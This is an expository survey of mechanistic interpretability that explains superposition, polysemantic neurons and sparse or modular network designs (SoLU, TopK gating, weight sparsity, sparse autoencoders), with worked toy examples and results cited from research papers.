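# Sparse and modular neural networks as an aid to reverse engineering, and whether they can store world knowledge

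## Features, neurons and the kinds of sparsity

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the outputs are good. The result is a program that nobody wrote and that, for most networks, nobody can read. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover this program from the weights. One approach is to build sparse or modular networks, in which few units are active at a time, most connections are missing, or the network divides into parts. Researchers hope the pieces of such a network are easier to understand than those of an ordinary one. Most of this work concerns language models, which take in text as a series of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predict the next token.

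### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this architecture in a way that suits reverse engineering. Each layer takes in a running vector, called the residual stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. At any depth, the stream equals the token's original vector plus everything the layers so far have added. The stream only carries information between layers and does no computing itself. Its coordinates are called residual channels. A small model has hundreds of them, and a large one can have tens of thousands.

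Attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes how strongly each token should draw on each earlier token and, separately, what information to copy. For example, when a string in computer code opens with a double quotation mark, a head can copy that information to the position where the string has to close.

The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, handles each token by itself, and it contains the neurons. For a residual stream h, the MLP computes

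output = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. Each neuron has a row of W₁, called its read vector, and a column of W₂, called its write vector. The neuron multiplies each residual channel by the matching entry of its read vector and adds up the products. The function σ turns that sum into the neuron's activation. The MLP then scales the write vector by the activation and adds the result to the stream.

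A neuron is a natural place to look for meaning because σ acts on each neuron separately. There is no such reason to look at individual residual channels in an ordinary model, since one could rotate the whole stream and adjust the matrices around it to match without changing the model's behavior. The stream is also crowded, because an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has channels. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the stream has already received output from about 100 times as many neurons as it has channels.

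### What reverse engineering has to recover

Elhage and colleagues compare reverse engineering a neural network to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, break it into three steps: split the network into simpler parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. By their standard, someone understands a network's decisions if knowledge of its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach some other concrete goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

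The first step in reverse engineering a network is to identify its parts, but it is not obvious what they are. Researchers would like to find features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "inside a quoted string". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds the causal condition that raising or lowering a feature's activation should change the behaviour that goes with it. If every neuron were monosemantic, meaning that it responded to only one feature, researchers could treat the neurons as the parts.

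Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the example of a well-known neuron in an image model that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Nobody has found a property shared by cats and cars that would explain this. If a unit in a later layer has a large positive weight from this neuron, the weight could pass on evidence of a cat or of a car, and we can't tell which from the weight alone. The ambiguity multiplies along a chain of neurons. Geva and colleagues (2020), cited in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. On a crude count, a path through three such neurons has nearly 50 possible readings.

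The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A network can represent a feature as a direction, which is a particular pattern of activity across many neurons, instead of giving it its own neuron. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The overlap causes some interference, but most features are absent from most inputs, so overlapping features are seldom present together. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small artificial networks do this, and conjectured that real networks are noisy simulations of much larger sparse ones. For large language models, superposition is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, and Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed that they can arise even when there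 are enough neurons for every feature.

### One small layer, wired in different ways

If the larger, sparser network is the readable one, it is natural to try training something closer to it directly. "Sparse" has several meanings here, which a toy example can distinguish. Suppose an MLP layer has four residual channels and eight neurons. Each neuron has four read weights and four write weights, so the layer has 64 weights, not counting the constants. In the dense version, all 64 are nonzero. With a smooth σ, which almost never outputs exactly zero, all eight neurons also have some activation on nearly every token.

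*Activation sparsity* means that only a few neurons are nonzero on any one input. Suppose the layer keeps its two largest activations and sets the other six to zero. Explaining what the layer does on a single token then involves two neurons instead of eight, though the next token may activate a different one of the 28 possible pairs. Every neuron is still connected to all four channels, so the wiring is no simpler than before.

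*Weight sparsity* means that most connections are fixed at zero for all inputs. If 48 of the 64 weights are permanently zero and each neuron reads from one channel and writes to one, the number of nonzero weights, which researchers call L0, is 16. All eight neurons can still be active on every token, but each has only two connections to explain. The zeros also make individual channels significant in a way they aren't in a dense model, because rotating the stream would make most of the zeros nonzero.

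Many large language models use *expert sparsity*, in a design called the mixture of experts, or MoE. With all 64 weights restored, the neurons in the example can be grouped into four experts of two. A small component called a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the highest-scoring one. Each token then uses 16 of the 64 weights. Different tokens can use different sets of 16, and none of the 64 weights is zero, so Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, class the mixture of experts as weight-dense. Expert sparsity overlaps with activation sparsity because the neurons in unused experts contribute nothing. However, it silences neurons in fixed blocks, so the router can select only four pairs of neurons instead of 28, and both neurons in the chosen expert can be active on every token they receive.

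*Modularity* is the degree to which a network splits into parts with few connections between them. It depends more on where the connections run than on how many there are. In the earlier layer with 16 nonzero weights, if neurons 1 to 4 use only channels 1 and 2, and neurons 5 to 8 use only channels 3 and 4, the layer splits into two halves that one could study separately. If the same 16 weights are rearranged so that every pair of channels shares a neuron, there is no clean split. A modular layer can also be dense inside its modules. If every connection within each half is nonzero, the layer has 32 nonzero weights but still no connections between the halves. The four experts above are not modules in this sense, because they all read from and write to the same four channels.

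| Version of the layer | Nonzero weights | Connections per neuron | Neurons active on one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 64 | 8 | 8 |
| Activation-sparse | 64 | 8 | 2, in any pairing |
| Weight-sparse | 16 | 2 | up to 8 |
| Expert-sparse | 64 | 8 | up to 2, from one fixed pair |
| Modular, dense within each half | 32 | 4 | up to 8 |

Designers can combine these restrictions. In the sparsest models that Gao and colleagues trained, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, and a separate rule leaves 1 activation in 4 nonzero. The kinds of sparsity are defined independently but are less independent in practice. The same researchers found that making the weights sparser also made residual stream activity sparser. Weight sparsity may also make single weights interpretable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the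 nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, which is not true of the dense models used for comparison.

### Readable by construction, or explained afterwards

All the designs above act on the network during training. Barez and colleagues call this interpretability by design. They treat readability as a matter of degree, since no current technique makes a model's computation completely or immediately understandable. The more common approach leaves the dense model unchanged and extracts features from it after training.

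The standard tool for that is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network trained on the activations at one place in the dense model. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer vector z in which few entries are nonzero, and its decoder D tries to rebuild h from z. In the basic version, training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the entries of z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. Counting the nonzero entries would measure sparsity more directly, but almost no small change alters the count, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Some later versions keep only the k largest entries. Ideally, each entry of z responds to one feature, which a researcher can name by examining the inputs that activate it. A transcoder uses the same kind of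 wide, sparse layer to predict a component's output from its input, so it stands in for a step of the model's computation rather than describing the model's state at one point, as an SAE does.

Researchers use either kind of unit to look for circuits. A circuit is the subset of a network's units and connections that carries out one behaviour. Gao and colleagues divide the network very finely. Each node is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a single read from or write to a residual channel, and each nonzero weight between two nodes is an edge. The smallest possible MLP circuit, one neuron that reads one channel and writes to one, has three nodes and two edges. Every neuron in the weight-sparse toy layer has this form, while a single neuron in the dense layer has eight edges.

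Researchers check a circuit by ablation, which means replacing a unit's value with zero, or with its average over many inputs (mean ablation), and observing how the model's behaviour changes. The circuit is sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and necessary if the behaviour fails when only the circuit is ablated. Both tests help assess faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches the model's actual computation, though Gao and colleagues caution that mean ablation is an imperfect measure of it.

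The weak point of explaining a model after training is that the explanation may not be faithful to the model. An SAE rebuilds activations only approximately, and whatever it misses goes unexplained. Researchers can measure this gap by running the dense model on the reconstructions in place of its real activations. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test of this kind on OpenAI's GPT-4, using an SAE with 16 million entries, in which the pretraining loss (the average error in predicting the next token) rose to the level of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's computing power. In a network that is readable by construction, the units under study are the ones the model computes with, so this particular gap does not arise. However, Sharkey and colleagues note that many attempts to train for readable activations produced models that were not competitive, and that superposition returned anyway. They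 also mention fine-tuning a trained model to make it more readable, which avoids training a new one from scratch.

### The number of concepts

Both approaches need a large network, because giving each concept its own unit takes at least as many units as there are concepts. Dense models seem to avoid needing that many by using superposition. A few units may be enough to close a quotation correctly, but world knowledge needs many more because its concepts are narrow and numerous. Elhage and colleagues give a reference to a specific famous person as one example of a feature. A capable language model has to deal with a vast number of people, places, chemicals, court cases and software libraries, most of which appear in very little of its training text.

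Gao and colleagues put the width of typical SAEs in the millions and that of their own weight-sparse models in the thousands. They suggest that closing this gap might remove some of the polysemantic units that remain in their circuits. Even 16 million entries were too few to reproduce GPT-4's activations without a large loss. A network might need fewer units than this, since it could pick out a rare concept through a combination of several readable units instead of a dedicated one. The central question about these designs is whether a readable network can hold the facts that a capable language model needs, either through such combinations or by being very large. The answer bears directly on whether any of these designs can reach advanced performance.

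## Why networks pack many features into few neurons

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a toy model that shows how a network can represent more concepts than it has units. A small network must compress a list of n features into a layer with only m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then reconstruct the list. The researchers generate the features artificially, so they know exactly what the network should represent, which nobody knows for a language model.

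### Rare features can share a dimension

Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is absent, with value zero, with probability S. Otherwise it takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction the network uses for feature i, and h is the compressed vector. The same matrix on its side, Wᵀ, reads the features back out, b holds one constant per feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

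L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i costs. Before the ReLU, output i contains every feature's value multiplied by that feature's overlap with i, which is the dot product Wᵢ·Wⱼ. If two directions are at right angles, their overlap is zero and the features don't interfere.

Without the ReLU, the network does best by giving each of the m most important features its own dimension and dropping the rest, however rare the features are. Adding the ReLU makes rarity matter. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features and 5 dimensions, each feature 30% less important than the one before. When every feature was always present, the network kept only the top five. As the researchers made the features rarer, the network represented more of them, starting with less important ones, which it stored as pairs pointing in opposite directions.

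The reason is easiest to see when a network has one dimension for two equally important features, each present with probability p. The network can keep the first feature and always output the average value of the second, for an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4. Or it can share the dimension, storing the first feature as a positive number and the second as a negative one. When only one feature is present, the ReLU recovers it exactly and sets the other to zero, so errors arise only when both are present, and the expected error is p²/3. If both features are always present, dropping one is better, with an error of 0.083 against 0.333. Sharing has about a ninth of the error of dropping at p = 0.1, and about a hundredth at p = 0.01. In the trained networks, the change from one strategy to the other was abrupt, and Elhage and colleagues compare it to a phase change in physics.

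### Five features in two dimensions

With five equally important features, each present 5% of the time, the best two-dimensional solution is a regular pentagon. Training often missed it, so the researchers fitted each model several times and kept the result with the lowest loss. Neighbouring directions lie 72 degrees apart and overlap by cos 72° = 0.31. Directions two steps apart are at 144 degrees and overlap by −0.81. If every direction has length 1 and b is zero, the network computes the following values before applying the ReLU:

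| Features present, each with value 1 | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 (two steps apart) | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only feature 1 is present, the ReLU removes all the negative interference, leaving 0.31 on each of feature 1's neighbours. A negative b can cancel this, but it also lowers the correct output, so the trained network uses a slightly negative b and makes the directions a little longer to compensate. When two neighbours occur together, the distortion is mild. The last row is the bad case, because feature 2 has the strongest output even though it is absent. If each feature is present on 5% of inputs, two or more occur together on only about 2% of inputs, so errors on those inputs add little to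 the average loss.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it receives:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The numerator is the feature's squared overlap with itself. The denominator adds up its squared overlaps with all features, including itself. For each feature in the pentagon,

Cᵢ = 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809²) = 1 / 2.5 = 0.4

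The five capacities add up to 2. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the total can never exceed the number of dimensions, which here is also 2. A network that kept two features and dropped three would have the same total, with capacities of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Superposition therefore divides the same total capacity among more features.

The loss is lowest when a little more capacity would reduce it equally for every feature that shares dimensions. Some features are important enough to get a whole dimension, and others get none. Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a toy model that squares its inputs instead of using a ReLU. In that model, the division depends on kurtosis, which measures how much of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. Features that are usually zero and otherwise take one of two opposite values can share dimensions only if they are present less than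 a third of the time. If they are present 1% of the time, the ones that share dimensions can differ in importance by a factor of about 50. Features above that range get their own dimensions, and the network doesn't represent those below it. The same rule can therefore produce both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons in a single layer.

### Storing many features is cheap

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, work out how far this can go in larger layers. They consider d neurons and m possible features, of which at most k are present on any input, and assume that each feature present adds its own direction to the activations. The number of neurons required depends on how the features are decoded. If any decoding algorithm is allowed, classical results from signal processing show that on the order of k log(m/k) neurons are enough. But a neuron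 in the next layer has only a weighted sum of the activations to work with. If a single weighted sum must recover each feature with a small error, they show that on the order of k² log m neurons are enough and that at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary.

Choosing feature directions at random gives a number of neurons that is sufficient. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so with enough neurons every overlap is smaller than ε/k, where k is the number of features present at once and ε is the acceptable error. The total interference from those k features is then less than ε. The number of neurons this construction needs depends much more on how many features occur together than on how many exist. For a million features, with up to ten present at once and an error below 0.5, which is enough to tell present from absent, it needs about 22,000 neurons.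 A billion features need only about 33,000, while allowing 20 of the million features at once instead of ten raises the requirement to about 88,000.

Garg and colleagues prove that adding the toy model's ReLU and constant b to the weighted sum does not improve how the requirement grows. They also point out that the result has limited implications for a whole network, because a next layer with d₂ neurons can take only d₂ weighted sums. It therefore can't read out millions of features separately, and has to use them while they are still mixed together.

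### Computing with them costs more

Elhage and colleagues tested a simple case of this by training a network to output the absolute value of each feature. A ReLU network can compute an absolute value exactly with two neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Their network had 100 features and only 40 neurons. When features were common, each neuron handled one feature. When features were rare enough, the neurons became polysemantic, and the network usefully approximated the absolute values of more features than it could have handled separately. Many of these neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. Such a neuron looks monosemantic if one examines only the inputs that activate it most strongly.

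Combining features is a harder task. The AND of two features, such as "inside a quoted string" and "the string opened with a double quotation mark", is a new feature that is present when both of them are. The obvious way to compute the AND of every pair of m features is to use one neuron per pair, computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which takes 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs far fewer. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features and activates if at least two of them are present. Averaging all the neurons whose subsets contain both members of a pair then shows whether that pair is present. Other features activate some of these neurons too, but the error in the average stays small because few features are present at a time. The number of neurons grows only as m^(2/3),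 up to logarithmic factors, even when the inputs are themselves in superposition.

Errors would build up if a network repeated this over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues alternate the AND layers with layers that reduce the interference. They show that a network of width d can then imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about d^1.5. They also prove that if a layer with random weights is wide enough, every pairwise AND can be read from it with a weighted sum. This is a problem for interpretability because a researcher may be able to read a feature from a model's activations even though the model never uses it.

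Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove limits on how few neurons a network can use to compute many features. Their network receives m features and has to compute the ANDs of m′ specified pairs. The same architecture must work for any list of m′ pairs, with only its parameters changing, so it needs at least as many parameter settings as there are lists. Specifying the parameters therefore takes at least on the order of m′ log m′ bits. This bound holds for any architecture, with or without superposition, even if the network makes mistakes on a fraction of inputs. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the network needs at least on the order of m′ log m′ parameters. A square layer of n neurons has n² weights, so the number of neurons must be at least of order √(m′ log m′). This means that n neurons can compute at most about n²/log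 n features, although they can store exponentially many.

The all-pairs construction is consistent with this limit, even though it produces more outputs than the limit seems to permit. Computing every pair is one fixed task, so the parameters don't have to encode a choice of pairs. Whatever reads the result makes that choice.

### Neurons saved and parameters saved

Adler and Shavit also give a network that comes close to their limits, with on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons and m′ log² m′ parameters. It uses far fewer neurons than a network with one neuron per output. Whether it saves parameters to a similar degree depends on what it is compared with.

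Take a list of a million ANDs over a million features. The counting argument requires at least 39 million bits of parameters. A network without superposition could use a million neurons, each with two nonzero incoming weights. It takes about 20 bits to specify one feature out of a million, so recording the wiring takes about 40 million bits. That is already within a few percent of the minimum, and superposition can hardly improve on it. What superposition can reduce is the number of neurons, from a million to a theoretical minimum of roughly 6,000 at one bit per weight. (The explicit construction needs more than that.)

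If the million-neuron layer is stored as an ordinary dense matrix, however, it has a trillion entries, nearly all of them zero, and superposition saves a great many parameters. So superposition saves neurons far more than parameters only when compared with a wide weight-sparse network. This is encouraging for readable sparse networks, since it suggests that running very wide layers is a bigger obstacle for them than holding the information. Elhage and colleagues make a related point when they argue that a model is limited by computing power, not by its number of neurons.

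The theory covers a much simpler setting than a language model. It deals with features that are either present or absent, and the size of Adler and Shavit's construction grows exponentially with the number present at once. Their tightest lower bounds also assume that the outputs come in a fixed order. Even so, *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of a toy network on the all-pairs problem, takes the gap between storing and computing as a sign that models are likely to face strong pressure to compute with as few neurons as possible. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) tries to relieve that pressure by adding neurons without adding parameters. It uses Scherlis and colleagues' capacity formula to argue that this makes the features in a small logical task less entangled.

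### Evidence from language models

Direct evidence of superposition in language models is harder to get, because nobody has a list of their true features. According to Hänni and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found in an early study that models represented some two-word sequences on small groups of neurons but not on any single neuron. Hänni and colleagues also mention a 2023 experiment on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, in which small changes to the activations barely affected the output. They call this weak evidence that the model corrects errors, as a network computing in superposition would have to.

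Feature counts also point towards superposition. Adler and Shavit cite an analysis of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that extracted about 12 million interpretable features. The researchers who did the analysis thought the full number was probably orders of magnitude larger. However, the count comes from sparse autoencoders, and Hänni and colleagues question how much can be learned about superposition from that method's success.

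Simple measurements of polysemanticity are weaker evidence. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) took the 30% of GPT-2's neurons that responded most strongly to each class of text in several datasets. In a set of film reviews, the two classes shared more than 60% of these neurons. Two random sets of this size would share 30% on average, and many of the shared neurons may be responding to what the two kinds of review have in common. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that the inputs that activate an apparently polysemantic neuron may share a word with several senses. For example, a neuron that activates for both river banks and savings banks could just be detecting the word "bank".

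The most systematic evidence comes from how models improve with size. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) starts from a version of the toy model in which some features are more frequent than others. It varies the amount of superposition using weight decay, a training term that normally shrinks weights. Strong decay produces weak superposition, in which the network represents roughly the most frequent features and ignores the rest. Reversing the decay, so that it pushes every feature's vector towards length 1, produces strong superposition, in which the network represents all the features with some overlap.

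In the weak case, almost all the loss comes from features that the network doesn't represent, so it depends on how often those features appear. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss should fall with width m as 1/m^(α−1). The experiments roughly matched this prediction. In the strong case, the loss comes from interference. The squared overlap between directions packed into m dimensions is typically about 1/m, so the loss falls as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies.

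Liu and colleagues then examined four families of openly available language models and report that the models show strong superposition and match the 1/m prediction. A vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens has to fit into at most a few thousand dimensions, so some overlap is unavoidable. The match is good evidence that superposition matters for the loss, but other theories also predict smooth improvement with size. The toy model also has no transformer layers, so it can explain only the part of the loss that comes from squeezing representations into a limited width.

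If the explanation is right, a network without superposition would be at a serious disadvantage to one of the same width with it. With α = 1.2, a value used in the experiments, doubling the width would halve the representation loss under strong superposition. Without superposition, doubling the width would cut the loss by only about 13%, and halving the loss would take 32 times the width. The network would also lose the rarest features first, including much world knowledge. Elhage and colleagues observe that language models contain information about people who are probably mentioned less than once in a million tokens. The estimate does not cover networks that identify rare concepts through combinations of units, because the toy model treats every feature as a separate item.

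### Some polysemantic neurons may be accidents

Polysemantic neurons can also appear without a shortage of dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes Lecomte and colleagues' explanation. Training starts from random weights, so two features may by chance both start out closest to the same neuron. Noise, or a penalty that encourages sparse activity, can then keep them together. The survey says that Lecomte and colleagues established this mechanism in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models.

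Such accidents could be common. If each of 1,000 features started out closest to a random one of 1,000 neurons, about 500 pairs of features would begin on the same neuron. With 10,000 neurons, there would still be about 50 pairs. Training may separate many of them, but extra width doesn't guarantee one feature per neuron.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* argues that evidence for superposition must include overlapping feature directions. It also argues that the stronger claim, that a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, requires recovering more features than dimensions. Few measurements on language models meet that standard, so the share of polysemantic neurons that became polysemantic by accident is unknown.

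The distinction affects whether a model can be made readable without performing worse. Separating features that share a neuron by accident need not make the model worse, because there are enough neurons for all of them. Removing real superposition means either adding neurons or accepting a higher loss. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, a penalty on activations eliminates superposition but raises the loss. According to Lecomte and colleagues, however, a similar kind of penalty can keep accidental mixtures from separating.

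## Letting only a few neurons fire

Training rewards a network for packing features together, but a designer can counteract this by making activations sparse, usually with a different nonlinear function in the MLP. Sparsity preserves a feature that has its own neuron but shrinks or removes one spread thinly over many neurons.

### Softmax Linear Units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried this on language models of up to 50 billion parameters. Many transformers use an activation function called GeLU, which is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x) and acts on each neuron separately. The researchers replaced it with

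SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x is the list of the neurons' input sums. The softmax turns the list into positive fractions that add up to 1, with the largest sums getting most of the total. Multiplying each sum by its fraction makes strongly activated neurons suppress weak ones. For example, SoLU turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). It leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to a quarter of its size.

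In preliminary experiments, SoLU made neurons much easier to read, but the models performed like ordinary ones that were 30–50% smaller, and larger models lost more. Adding a LayerNorm after SoLU recovered the lost performance. A LayerNorm subtracts the average activation and rescales the results to a standard size. With this addition, SoLU models from 1 to 64 layers performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size. Most benchmark results were also similar, though the ordinary models seemed better on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and the SoLU models at arithmetic.

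To measure interpretability, some of the researchers judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes per neuron looking at text on which it was strongly active, and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the interpretable share from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. The researchers did not know why, but suggested that neurons in larger models may represent concepts too sophisticated to recognise in two minutes.

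The LayerNorm also undoes part of the design. Suppose feature A has its own neuron and produces the input sums (4, 0, 0, 0), while feature B is spread over two neurons and produces (1, 1, 0, 0). SoLU turns these into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), so B looks negligible. The LayerNorm then rescales both to the same overall size, giving about (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) and (1, 1, −1, −1), so later layers receive B at full strength. B is lost only when A is also present, because A's neuron then gets nearly all of the softmax weight.

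Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". One of them sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Far more of the weak activations came from unrelated text after the LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and not blinded, but the problem could not have shown up in the readability ratings, which used only strong activations from before the LayerNorm. In a note added later, they said they had become more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activations, especially when a design optimises for those activations to look clean. They also took the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition, because it came with a change that allowed superposition again.

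### Ambiguity without superposition

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but individual neurons could still be polysemantic.

They explain the result with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four equally common features, A to D, never occur together, and each is followed by a different token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but otherwise has to split its prediction among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model can always narrow the choice to two tokens. The loss is then ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

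Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture cannot produce fully monosemantic language models, and turned to sparse autoencoders instead. But their example depends on a shortage of neurons. With three neurons, one each for A, B and C, the loss would be zero and the model would gain nothing by mixing features. A wide enough layer might therefore avoid much of the problem, although language contains so many distinctions that some shortage is likely to remain. The advantage of mixing features also comes from the loss function used to train language models. Under squared error, solutions with and without mixed features can perform equally well.

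### Monosemantic neurons through negative biases

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger studied such a case in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022). They generated 512 artificial features, with about eight present at a time, and compressed them into 64 dimensions with a fixed random matrix. They then trained a network with one layer of neurons to recover the original features, using squared error as the loss. To test whether a neuron was monosemantic, they presented the features one at a time and checked whether a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of the neuron's summed responses.

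Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss at different learning rates but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and another five had two. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features.

The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases (the constants added before the ReLU), which filter out interference as in the pentagon example. Random directions in 64 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.125, so eight other features add interference of roughly 0.2 to a feature whose value lies between 0 and 1. In one trained network, monosemantic neurons stayed at zero until their feature reached about 0.4, high enough to exclude most of this interference.

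Jermyn and colleagues then started training with every bias near −1. At first no neuron was active, so the network could not learn. A decay term slowly moved the biases towards zero until neurons began to activate, and the researchers switched it off for the second half of training. The resulting networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with about the same loss as before. On a harder task, computing absolute values, a negative starting bias worked only if the decay was also slow.

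Even the most monosemantic networks had some polysemantic neurons, about as many as the input had dimensions (33 for 32 dimensions, 65 for 64 and 130 for 128). The researchers found that these neurons together add a small, nearly linear correction to every output, but they could not explain the neurons in the most polysemantic networks, even though they knew exactly which features the input contained.

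Adding neurons reduced the loss until there were as many neurons as features. Beyond that point, extra neurons mostly increased the number of monosemantic ones. The negative starting bias slightly raised the loss in networks with 256 to 512 neurons and slightly lowered it in wider ones. This fits the view, which the researchers hold only weakly, that polysemantic neurons arise partly because a network has too few neurons.

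Wider layers need more computing power, so the researchers tried to compensate by removing connections. They chose which connections to keep at random before training and left the pattern fixed. Even modest sparsity raised the loss so much that a dense layer did better with the same amount of computing. The experiments therefore didn't show how to offset the computing that the extra neurons need. They also provide little evidence about what happens when features greatly outnumber neurons, as they probably do in a language model.

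### Keeping only the largest activations

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, applied a hard limit to a small language model. Its MLP layers compute

MLP(x) = V_out TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

The TopK gate keeps the K largest activations and sets the others to exactly zero. Rescaling can't restore an activation that has been set to zero, though it can restore one that SoLU has only weakened.

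Each model has five layers and 256 residual channels and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. The researchers trained 35 models, one for each combination of seven widths and five settings for K. The width multiplier M, the number of MLP neurons per residual channel, ranged from 1 to 64. K was 8, 16, 32 or 64, and the fifth setting had no gate, which gave a dense model for comparison. For most experiments they used the model with M = 32 and K = 8, which has 8,192 neurons in each layer and keeps at most eight active on a token.

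They scored readability with a procedure called AutoInterp. For each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, the language model GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of the text that activated the neuron most strongly. It then used only that description to judge which of 20 new examples activated the neuron, as half of them did. The score is the share it judged correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
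|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, equal loss | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, equal width | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, K = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Comparison with a dense model of equal width shows that extra neurons explain only a small part of the gain. The researchers also examined 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each. One responds to loud noises, another to verbs of planning, and another to the lesson at the end of a story.

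### What automated readability scores measure

AutoInterp is a form of *detection*, in which the scoring model judges whether a whole passage fits a description. *Fuzzing* is a stricter variant. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a version in which the scoring model is given passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether every marked token fits. Both scores measure how well a short description predicts when a unit is active.

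A neuron can score highly and still be somewhat polysemantic. Suppose that 90% of a neuron's active examples contain one feature and 10% contain an unrelated one. A description of the first feature alone would classify 95% of a balanced test correctly. If descriptions never matched an inactive example, the sparse model's average of 0.866 would mean that they missed about 27% of the active examples. On the same assumption, descriptions for the dense model of equal loss would have missed 79%. This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning. Korznikov and colleagues also sampled active examples in proportion to their strength, which gives less weight to the weak activations where SoLU's unrelated features appeared.

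Descriptions that are too broad can also score well. If a neuron responds only to the German word "die", the description "German text" will score nearly perfectly on a test whose inactive examples are all in English.

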